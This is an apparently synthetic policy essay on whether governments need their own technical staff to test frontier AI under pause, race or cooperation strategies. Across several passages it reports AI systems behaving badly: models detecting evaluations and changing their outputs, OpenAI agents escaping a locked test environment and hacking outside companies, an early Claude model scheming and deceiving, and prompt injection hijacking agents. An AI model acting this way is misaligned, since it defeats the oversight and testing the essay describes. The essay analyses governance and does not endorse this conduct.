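# Government in-house technical expertise on frontier AI as a goal shared by different strategies

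## What is in-house government expertise on frontier AI?

In-house government expertise on frontier AI means specialists employed by a government who can test the most capable AI models, judge technical claims about them and advise decision-makers. The best-known employers of such specialists are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a testing centre inside the US Commerce Department. Private companies build nearly all of these models, so a government without its own specialists learns about them mostly from the firms that sell them, or from outside researchers.

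People who agree on little else about advanced AI recommend that governments acquire this expertise. Some want to stop frontier development, and others want their own country to develop advanced AI first. Whether one investment can serve such different aims depends on what the expertise consists of, and the usual terms for it are less precise than they seem.

### Frontier AI and how people test it

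Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, from writing code to answering chemistry questions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats frontier AI as the subset of general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writing group comes mainly from Beijing institutions, uses a broader definition. It includes robots and software agents that run on such models, and sets no fixed threshold of size or computation.

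Lawmakers tend to define frontier AI with a numerical threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 sets it at 10^26 operations of training computation, and the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. Both thresholds will become outdated as training becomes more efficient. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold every year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take a tenth of that in about two years on the slow estimate, or about seven months on the fast one. Thresholds based on cost have the same problem. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of a vetoed 2024 California bill that would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading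 model on a base whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. Winter and Bullock would rather leave the definition to an agency that can update it, which would require staff who can tell where the frontier is.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists the questions British testers had taken up by May 2024: whether a model could help someone mount a cyber-attack, whether it offered expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could do harm, whether it could act on its own in ways people would struggle to control, and whether users could get round its safeguards.

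Results from such tests need interpreting. Barnett warns that benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems, often miss important capabilities, and that their scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), frontier models can detect with up to 80 percent accuracy when someone is evaluating them, and their outputs change when they do.

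Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it. The timing matters because a government can do little after release. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. Security testing therefore has to happen before release, and it requires both access to the model and people who know how to use that access. Barnett argues that governments should monitor models even earlier, during development, because no one can prove to other states that a company has deleted every copy of a finished model.

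### Three abilities

"Technical expertise" covers three abilities that a government can have separately: testing models, reading technical evidence from others, and hiring and keeping the people who do this work.

In cyber-security testing, for example, a tester might give a model a task that normally requires a professional with ten years' experience, provide the tools that person would use, and record whether the model completes it. UK AISI has reported frontier models completing tasks at that level. To produce a result like this, a government needs someone who can build a realistic task, get the model to perform at its best, and notice when a flaw in the task caused a pass or a failure.

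Another job is reading the evidence that developers provide about the safety of their models. Developers write safety reports, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now requires detailed ones. Some developers also make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. If a report concludes that a new model gives no serious help to someone building a biological weapon, an official has to judge whether the tests support that conclusion. The official needs to check whether the company tested the version it plans to release and how hard the testers tried to get a dangerous answer. The official also needs to check whether they switched off the safeguards, so that they measured what help the model can give and not just how often it refuses.

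These questions arise in practice. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, substantially different from the one it released. They also cite research in which outside testers often got much lower scores than developers had reported. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, lists the ability to tell a robust finding from an artefact of the test among the scarcest skills in the field. It proposes concentrating that skill in one national body, but acknowledges that there may then be nobody outside the body who can check its work.

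To hire a researcher from a frontier company, a government has to persuade them to take the job and complete the appointment before they accept another offer. Winter and Bullock note that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude, and that US government hiring is slow and outdated. Still, in its early days the American institute recruited Paul Christiano, who pioneered a standard method of training models on human feedback, and the British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, a prominent safety researcher. Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts for emergencies. This might well help, though reservists would work for other employers the rest of the time.

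A government can have one of these abilities without the others. Japan's institute planned to use evaluations by its foreign partners and announced that it would not do its own research and development, so it needs people who can interpret evaluations more than people who can run them. Founding an institute also does not by itself give a government technical skill. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026 and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical safety and evaluation.

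In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) name three uses for the specialists: informing policy priorities, turning policies into workable rules, and enforcing compliance. Of these, only enforcing compliance requires legal power.

### What expertise is not

Expertise is knowing whether a model is dangerous. It is separate from authority, the legal power to demand access to the model or block its release, and governments often have only one of the two.

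The first safety institutes had no regulatory powers. The American centre, housed in the standards agency NIST, still works through "voluntary agreements" with developers, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions outside the US and China and found that almost every evaluation body there lacks the power to act on its findings. The EU's AI Office is the main exception. Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* notes that the Office, unlike the national institutes, enforces legally binding rules. But Winter and Bullock report that the EU is struggling to fill critical AI posts, so its expertise may not match its authority.

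In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws that nobody had known about. Winter and Bullock note that releasing a similarly capable model to the public without warning would probably have broken no law. A government tester could have seen the danger without having any means of stopping the release.

Some people worry about the reverse, that officials who gain the capacity to regulate will look for things to regulate. Winter and Bullock take this worry seriously, but answer that evaluating models and recruiting staff are not powers that are easily abused, and that elected politicians should oversee whatever powers come later. That seems right but incomplete, because some of the access that expertise depends on may come from authority that a government has not yet used. Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government probably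 helped the institutes negotiate access to models, because a company that refuses a voluntary request may face a compulsory one later.

Government use of AI is also different from in-house expertise. A police force that buys a system to summarise case files may have thousands of users but nobody who can test the underlying model, and the policing paper argues that individual forces cannot each build that skill. A safety institute could also be very good at testing models in a country whose ministries barely use them. Official figures on "AI in government" often measure adoption, and high adoption is not evidence of in-house expertise.

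### Intermediate goals and three scenarios

People who argue for in-house expertise treat it as an intermediate goal. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defines an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Its example from global health is "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines", which falls between wanting people to live longer and funding a given laboratory. In late 2022, the think tank contacted 229 people knowledgeable about AI governance and received 107 responses. The survey also asked for each respondent's "theory of victory", meaning an overall plan for how humanity gets through the development of transformative AI with a good outcome.

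Theories of victory differ a great deal, and three broad scenarios cover most of the disagreement that matters here.

In a **pause**, states halt or slow frontier development. Under the plan Barnett describes, they prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that would let developers get around the limit. Each state also lets its rivals verify that it is taking these steps. People could go on using existing models, unless those models are catastrophically dangerous.

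In a **race**, states compete to lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes, but opposes, an extreme version in which the US government takes charge of development, keeps powerful AI from its adversaries and tries to build superintelligence first. Governments can also race by backing private companies and not interfering with them. A government that races can still keep the option to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that preventing autocratic states from dominating through AI should be a key US priority, but also that the project's leaders should be able to abandon the sprint if there is compelling evidence that they cannot finish it safely.

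In the **cooperation** scenario, frontier development continues and states manage it by agreement. The World Internet Conference, for example, proposes evaluations that produce comparable results across countries, checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments, shared incident reporting, and help for countries that lack the tools.

The scenarios overlap. A lasting pause would need an agreement, and Barnett and Scher expect reality to mix their scenarios, which include one where states slow each other down by threatening sabotage. States may also move between scenarios as their beliefs change. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between pausing and racing, depending on how much they fear catastrophe and the gap between their capabilities. Pausing is rational for both if both are fearful enough, while a race is the only stable outcome if they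 fear catastrophe too little. In some intermediate cases, both would prefer a mutual pause but each suspects that the other would cheat. In others, the leader would stop while the laggard keeps racing to catch up.

A goal is cross-strategy if people who favour a pause, a race or cooperation would each have reason to support it. Many sensible goals fail this test. A ban on large training runs suits those who want a pause but defeats the purpose of a race, while a crash programme of national data centres helps a race and undermines a pause. A cross-strategy goal therefore has to help each camp without doing any of them more harm than good. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) similarly calls a government capability "no-regret" if it helps without backfiring.

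Being useful across scenarios is a weaker property than being useful to people with different strategies. Sarma and colleagues list government technical expertise and the capability to evaluate AI systems among investments that are "robust across scenarios", but their scenarios differ mainly in when transformative AI arrives and by what technical route, and their chapter on strategy takes American leadership as the aim. An investment can help someone who wants to win an AI race, whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and still work against someone who wants the race called off.

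### Where the institutes came from

Most of the relevant government bodies are very new. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. It renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute that month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave, meaning technical government bodies with a clear safety mandate whose work centers on evaluations. By October 2024 they also counted similar bodies in the EU (the AI Office), Canada, Singapore and France. China had an AI Safety Network, but they found little government involvement in it.

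The idea spread through summits. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, over twenty countries affirmed the role of AI safety institutes (Mohanty and Bharadwaj 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*). An international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024, with experts from nine countries and the EU, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

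Both institutes have been renamed. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to a later note on NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, and took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in 2026.

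## Why might it help under a pause, a race and cooperation alike?

Winter and Bullock make the most developed case for in-house expertise as a goal that different strategies share. They call their approach "radical optionality", meaning that it keeps several courses of action open until people know more. They want governments to hold back from heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. That means collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, securing model weights and, most importantly in their view, hiring specialists.

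The argument has four premises. Transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, may arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. Because it would have major military uses, governments will end up overseeing it in some way. The institutions for that oversight take years to build. If these premises are true, a government that waits for clear evidence will start too late, and one that writes detailed rules now will probably write the wrong ones. Governments can still hire technical staff and learn to test models now, which should be useful whatever rules they later adopt.

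### How strong are the premises?

Winter and Bullock do not defend the ten-year premise, but it has become easier to accept since they wrote in April 2026. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI models cannot yet build their successors without human help but might be able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei has commercial reasons to talk up Anthropic's technology, but he said this while announcing a delay to the company's next model.

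Winter and Bullock support the premise about uncertainty with history. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to address home taping early, but the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. The hands-off American approach to the early internet has held up better. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, reaches a similar view from the study of public administration. Governments may entrench weak measures if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for better evidence. Xavier therefore wants public bodies to design rules that stay usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but acknowledges having no empirical test of this proposal.

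The argument for government involvement in AI draws on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Even people who think governments overregulated nuclear power accept some law about who may own a bomb. Winter and Bullock suspect that those who would leave AI entirely to the market tacitly assume it will never become that powerful. That seems right, but the need for government involvement doesn't by itself establish a need for in-house expertise. A government could be a customer, a regulator or an owner and try to buy its technical judgement from outside, although even the main proposals for private governance include a competent public office to supervise the private regulators.

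The claim that capacity takes years to build is more open to dispute. Britain's testers were at work about a year after the government announced its taskforce, so a determined government can evidently build basic capacity quickly. Giving specialists a formal legal role probably takes longer. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, recommends building up the American testing centre's staff, funding and computing power, and requiring developers to submit models to it only once it can handle the work.

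The premises are also in some tension, because short timelines make the work more urgent but reduce how much a new institution can achieve. If transformative AI arrives in two years and a competent institution takes five to build, the institution comes too late for the transition itself. If transformative AI is thirty years away, there is little hurry. The argument is strongest for dates in between.

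Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit. They argue that even if there is a 95 percent chance of wasting the money, a 5 percent chance of improving the most important transition in human history would repay the cost a thousand times over. This argument justifies risking money but not causing harm, because a 5 percent chance of helping isn't worth taking if it comes with a 5 percent chance of comparable damage. They accept this and warn governments against counterproductive measures. So the case for in-house expertise depends on whether it could do damage in some futures.

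### What each scenario requires

Winter and Bullock say their approach should work well in "a wide variety of futures", and test this on two writers with very different views. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the US government to take over development in an "AGI Manhattan Project". Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, wants to avoid centralised development and favours technologies that help defenders. Aschenbrenner's project would go better with informed officials in charge, and Buterin's open future is more likely if officials have an alternative to an emergency takeover. A pause and a race are a harder test because supporters of each are trying to prevent the other.

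Under a **pause**, someone has to define what developers may not do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by the American legislators Sanders and Casar, would ban any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. To apply that definition, a tester would have to try the modifications and judge how easy they were, because a company's description of its model would not be enough.

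Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has rules and a process for reviewing models. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), the head of this regulator could redefine "advanced" AI as the technology changes and would have complete access to companies' digital and physical infrastructure. That access would be of little use if the regulator's inspectors couldn't tell a forbidden training run in a data centre from ordinary service to customers.

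If the regulator never becomes competent, this pause either continues indefinitely or ends on bad evidence, so people who dislike the pause and want it to be short have a strong reason to staff the regulator well. Someone who wants a permanent ban would still need people to detect violations, but would have less use for people who can judge when it is safe to resume.

In a **race**, the government wants to use powerful models sooner than its rivals, and it needs to know which ones it can rely on. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, an America First Policy Institute brief supporting the Trump administration's AI policy, makes this case. The institute reports that some federal agencies are delaying or abandoning AI agents, which can browse the web, run code and take other actions with little supervision, because they lack authoritative security guidance. Their concern is partly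 justified, since an attacker can hide malicious instructions in an ordinary email or web page and hijack an agent that reads it. Specialists who could say which agents are safe for which jobs would speed up adoption. The institute also wants specialists to check foreign models and tell national security leaders how the United States compares with its adversaries.

Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, adds that technical staff help a government buy good AI products without overpaying and test them independently of the seller. Without such staff, a government becomes easier for its suppliers to influence. But Vaintrob also warns that other countries may see the American government's adoption of AI as a threat and speed up their own. Expertise that makes a state more confident about racing could leave everyone worse off. Tests of a model's cyber-attack abilities are also useful to attackers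 as well as defenders.

Under **cooperation**, states need to check each other's claims. Britain's institute has shared results from pre-deployment testing with its American counterpart, and the two have tested models together. A country without its own specialists has to trust such results without checking them or ignore them. OpenAI says that if countries have no shared way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, competitive pressure may grow and countries may struggle to tell when they need stronger safeguards. The company suggests that the network of safety institutes could develop shared methods and, in time, help governments assess whether agreed safeguards are working.

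These examples mostly concern friendly countries. OpenAI writes about coordination among democracies, and Winter and Bullock write about sharing with close allies. Cooperation between the United States and China would need inspectors who can detect cheating by a capable opponent, which is much harder than sharing information with an ally. Expertise is necessary for such an agreement, but there is less reason to think it would be enough.

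### What a slowdown would ask of officials

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories, who included senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, so that the option would exist if it were ever needed.

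A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the industry may have to pace development to give society time to adapt. A company that slows down alone falls behind those that don't (the "prisoner's dilemma"), which helps explain why its employees would turn to the government. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the groundwork has to come first, because otherwise companies and governments will be unable to coordinate, or will have to do it by much worse means.

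Amodei's proposals show how much groundwork that could be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) describes what these would involve. Developers would assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, long before release. Government agencies or third parties they license would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. The embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, much as bank examiners work on site.

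The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to develop its successors. To enforce it, officials would have to know what a company's engineers and AI agents are doing with the model day by day. Without enforcement, the company decides how long to wait. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic adopted 14. The safety nonprofit METR, which assesses Anthropic by agreement, found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. To regulate self-improvement, a state would need to be able to make or check such measurements.

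According to Parekh, Amodei considered two ways to pace the frontier. A government could limit the computation that companies spend on capabilities research, or it could block models that reach a certain level of capability without matching safety and security. Amodei now prefers blocking models, because this rewards companies for making them safer. Blocking models also demands far more of the regulator. An inspector can check a limit on computation largely from records of chips and their use, but a government needs people who can test both a model's capabilities and its safeguards to decide whether they match.

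Amodei's plan is to slow development, seek coordination with China on safety, and keep export controls in place so that the United States stays ahead. This combines elements of a pause, cooperation and a race, so officials carrying it out would need the skills for all three at once.

### Helping in every scenario and helping on average

Some supporters claim that expertise helps in every scenario, and others could reasonably claim only that it helps on average. A made-up example shows how different these claims are. Suppose that government capacity is worth +4 under a pause, +5 under cooperation and −3 in a race, where it mainly helps states race harder. Suppose also that a pause and cooperation are equally likely. If p is the probability of a race, the average value is:

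4.5 × (1 − p) − 3 × p = 4.5 − 7.5p

This is positive only while p, the chance of a race, is below 60 percent. The capacity is worth +1.5 on average if p is 40 percent and −1.5 if p is 80 percent. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

If all three values were positive, people could disagree completely about how likely each scenario is and still support the investment over doing nothing. Once one value is negative, they have to agree on the probabilities too. Two people who accept every value in the example will reach opposite conclusions if one puts the chance of a race at 40 percent and the other at 80 percent.

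The result also depends on how bad the race outcome is. If the harm is −1, the investment is worthwhile until the chance of a race reaches about 82 percent. If the harm is −6, it is worthwhile only until about 43 percent. The −3 itself contains a judgement about strategy. Someone who wants the United States to win a race would enter a positive number, because they would count a stronger American government as a benefit, while someone who wants a pause might enter a negative number for the same result. Both could support the investment, but the person who wants a pause would be betting that the race doesn't happen.

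The example unrealistically treats the chance of a race as fixed. Expertise could make a race less likely by making governments good enough at verification to trust an agreement, or more likely by persuading a leading state that it can race safely. Winter and Bullock don't try to estimate either effect, but for people who want a pause, these effects could matter more than anything that happens within a given scenario.

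### What Winter and Bullock say to their critics

Winter and Bullock reply to the worry that officials with more capacity will regulate too much. They argue that testing and hiring are hard to abuse, and that officials who understand little about a technology are more likely to respond to a sudden crisis with clumsy and overly harsh rules. This is plausible, but their defence becomes weaker once testers acquire powers. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the American testing centre would evaluate models and recommend safeguards but could not block a release. Under Amodei's outline, the government could stop a training run. A single new law could turn the first arrangement into the second, with the same staff. That would appeal to people who want strict regulation, and it gives those who fear it a fair reason to be suspicious.

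Another objection is that citizens have less say when agencies speed up their response by skipping public consultation or writing rules that a legislature would normally write. Winter and Bullock accept that governments have to balance speed against democratic input, but reply that an unprepared government is more likely to end up with something really undemocratic, such as Aschenbrenner's crash project. The objection applies more to fast rule-making than to employing people who understand AI. Still, it matters where those people work. Vaintrob warns that if most government bodies have little AI expertise, the few that use the technology well may expand their influence. Winter and Bullock rely on Congress to oversee the agencies, which would be hard if Congress depended on those same agencies to understand the models.

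Winter and Bullock take concentration of power even more seriously. A government could use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They think this may already be happening in the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, where the government appears to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies against a company that took a lawful position in a contract negotiation. They therefore leave broader emergency powers out of their recommendations. They also suggest that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

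They consider it "quite unlikely" that being very good at safety evaluations would itself contribute to bad outcomes. They offer little support for this, and it is probably the weakest of their replies. A team that tests how well a model can break into computer networks also learns what the model could do for the team's own government.

### Is knowledge the bottleneck?

A critic could accept all of this and still say that governments already know enough to act but lack the will. Winter and Bullock provide some evidence for this view. They note that hardly anyone publicly opposes more investment in testing, which AI companies, civil society and the White House's AI Action Plan all support. Yet people in Washington have treated the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill to create a federal evaluation scheme, as a messaging bill with no serious chance of passing.

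Events late in 2026 support the same conclusion. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, and that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Dario Amodei's plan regulatory capture. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) reports that members of the incoming Congress want to regulate. But their bills would have to survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers light regulation, and more testers at the Commerce Department would not change the number of votes needed to override it.

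In the illustration, a lack of will reduces the benefits of expertise under a pause or cooperation, because officials will not act on what they know. It may not reduce the harm in a race, where officials have plenty of will to act. If the benefits fall to +1 each and the harm stays at −3, investing in expertise has a positive expected value only if the chance of a race is below 25 percent.

Winter and Bullock could reply that political will can appear suddenly, and that a government can then use only the capacity it has already built. Knowledge can also create that will. Altman described the July escape as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios, and it led OpenAI to pause its model training. But this took a real incident at his own company, and it's unclear whether a government test report would have had the same effect.

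A further worry is that technical staff may themselves favour faster development. Many of the best candidates come from frontier companies, and the British government has made recruiting from them a performance target for its institute. These recruits may bring their old employers' views with them. But the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" worked at those companies too, so someone can work at a frontier lab and still want the ability to slow down. Because the signatories chose to sign, the letter is weak evidence of how common their view is. What staff are told to do may matter more than what they believe, and supporters of in-house expertise differ a great deal on what staff should be told to do.

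### Do the supporters want the same thing?

Opposed camps make similar proposals on hiring and funding. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to establish the American testing centre in law and give it $50–100 million a year. The centre has received $30 million in total since its founding in 2024. OpenAI also wants a permanent, properly funded centre that can hire quickly and pay competitively. Vaintrob, writing for the research organisation Forethought, recommends higher pay, faster hiring and enough money for NIST, the centre's parent agency, and lists technical expertise among "win-win" measures that make government use of AI both faster and safer.

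They want the specialists for different purposes. The America First Policy Institute would make the centre a "front door" where companies can ask for government help, including with deregulation, and would have it oppose foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act in international bodies. An advocate of cooperation might end up negotiating against this version of the centre. OpenAI wants the centre to test the most capable models and track self-improvement, within a federal framework that overrides state laws on the same risks. Vaintrob is more concerned that the government can handle existential dangers and remain independent of the companies that supply its AI.

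They also need different amounts of capacity. OpenAI would require an evaluation before release, but would let a developer go ahead without penalty if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore be only as binding as the centre's capacity allowed, and that the centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A small, overworked centre would still be useful to a government that wants advice on which models to buy. Under OpenAI's scheme, though, it would mostly let models through by missing its deadlines, and under Sanders and Casar's bill it could leave the whole industry waiting.

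## Why not rely on outside experts?

A government that doubts it can staff a testing centre properly could leave the testing to outside experts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), whose authors include former AI officials from the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST, argues that people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way are the scarcest resource and increasingly work in the private sector.

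Four kinds of outside body could do the testing. Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, examine models with the developer's cooperation. Licensed verifiers would be private firms that a government authorises to check developers. Self-regulatory organisations are bodies that an industry funds to police its members. Federally funded research and development centres are non-profit laboratories that work for the US government under long-term agreements.

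| | Who pays | Who grants access to models | Who sees classified information | Who answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Donors, and in some cases developers | The developer, release by release | Usually nobody | The evaluator, through its reputation |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, as a customer | The developer, as a condition of certification | Only staff the government clears | The verifier, which can lose its licence, and the office that licensed it |
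| Self-regulatory organisation | Mostly industry | Its members, voluntarily at first | Unsettled | Its board, and a public supervisor if it has one |
| Federally funded research centres | The federal government | The developer, through a government agency | Cleared staff | The agency that takes the final decision |
| Government staff | The taxpayer | The developer, unless a law compels it | Cleared staff | Officials, to the legislature and the courts |

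Government staff don't have an advantage over outside experts in every respect. CAISI, the American testing centre, depends on voluntary agreements for access to models, just as METR does.

Independent evaluators have already found important problems. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic disclosed this in its own report on the model and released a later version that it said had largely fixed the problem. The outcome was good, but Anthropic decided whether to give Apollo access, follow its advice and disclose its findings. According to the Council on Foreign Relations essay, companies normally grant access at their discretion, under non-disclosure agreements. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may therefore be denied access to its next model.

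Outside evaluators' financial ties to AI developers may be a smaller problem than their lack of access to classified information. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of models and computing credits. But an evaluator without security clearances can't know, for example, which step a hostile weapons programme is stuck on, so it can't tell whether a model would supply that step.

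### The case for private governance

Some people see the shortage of expertise in government as a reason to build private institutions instead. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, make this argument in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They think that legislatures and agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that pure self-regulation doesn't hold companies to those demands. Under their plan, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them, and each AI company has to buy the services of one regulator. Competition gives the regulators a reason to invent better and cheaper ways of checking models, and they can pay market salaries to the people who do it.

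Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that opt in. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models, which would give them a reason to join. Several certifiers could also try different methods at once, which is attractive if, as Winter and Bullock argue, nobody yet knows how best to govern advanced AI.

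The most influential proposal came in July 2026 from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the brokerage firms it regulates and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and would have to compete with frontier companies for staff. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Hassabis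 says it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

Private bodies might also be less exposed to politics. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. Developers already had reason to agree. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that in June American export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, and that OpenAI significantly changed one of its own at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted to the safety problems it had found. With a published standard, developers would at least know in advance what requirements they had to meet.

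I think this is a strong case for doing much of the work outside government.

 It is a much weaker case for doing without public experts, because somebody has to supervise the private ones.

### Who would supervise the private regulators?

Hadfield and Clark's market needs a licensing office, and Ball's certifiers need an authority to approve them. This oversight would be hard because developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, so a verifier could win customers by being lenient. The Council on Foreign Relations essay compares industry-funded evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

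In many industries, a licensing office could catch a lenient verifier by looking at results, such as how many people its customers' products injure. This doesn't work for catastrophes that have never happened. If no model has yet helped anyone start a pandemic, a careful verifier and a careless one have the same record. The office would have to repeat some of the tests itself, so it needs its own testers.

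FINRA also depends on a public supervisor, the SEC, from which it draws its authority. Fortune (2026) points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. This makes the SEC a legally convenient supervisor for an AI standards body, but its staff are experts in securities, so it would have to hire people who understand frontier models or borrow them from an agency like CAISSI.

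Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, concludes from the history of finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also wants developers' decisions to be checked against the public interest. Hassabis is closer to these critics than the word "self-regulatory" suggests, since the proposed body would have federal oversight and would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests relevant to national security.

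Secrecy is another problem. The Council on Foreign Relations essay notes that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, but a frontier testing body would soon produce some. Its early access to every leading company's models would also make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The essay also predicts that allied governments would be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

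### The Accord on Super Intelligence

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and it seemed that the standards body would have a public supervisor. But on 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that they had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. The new authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

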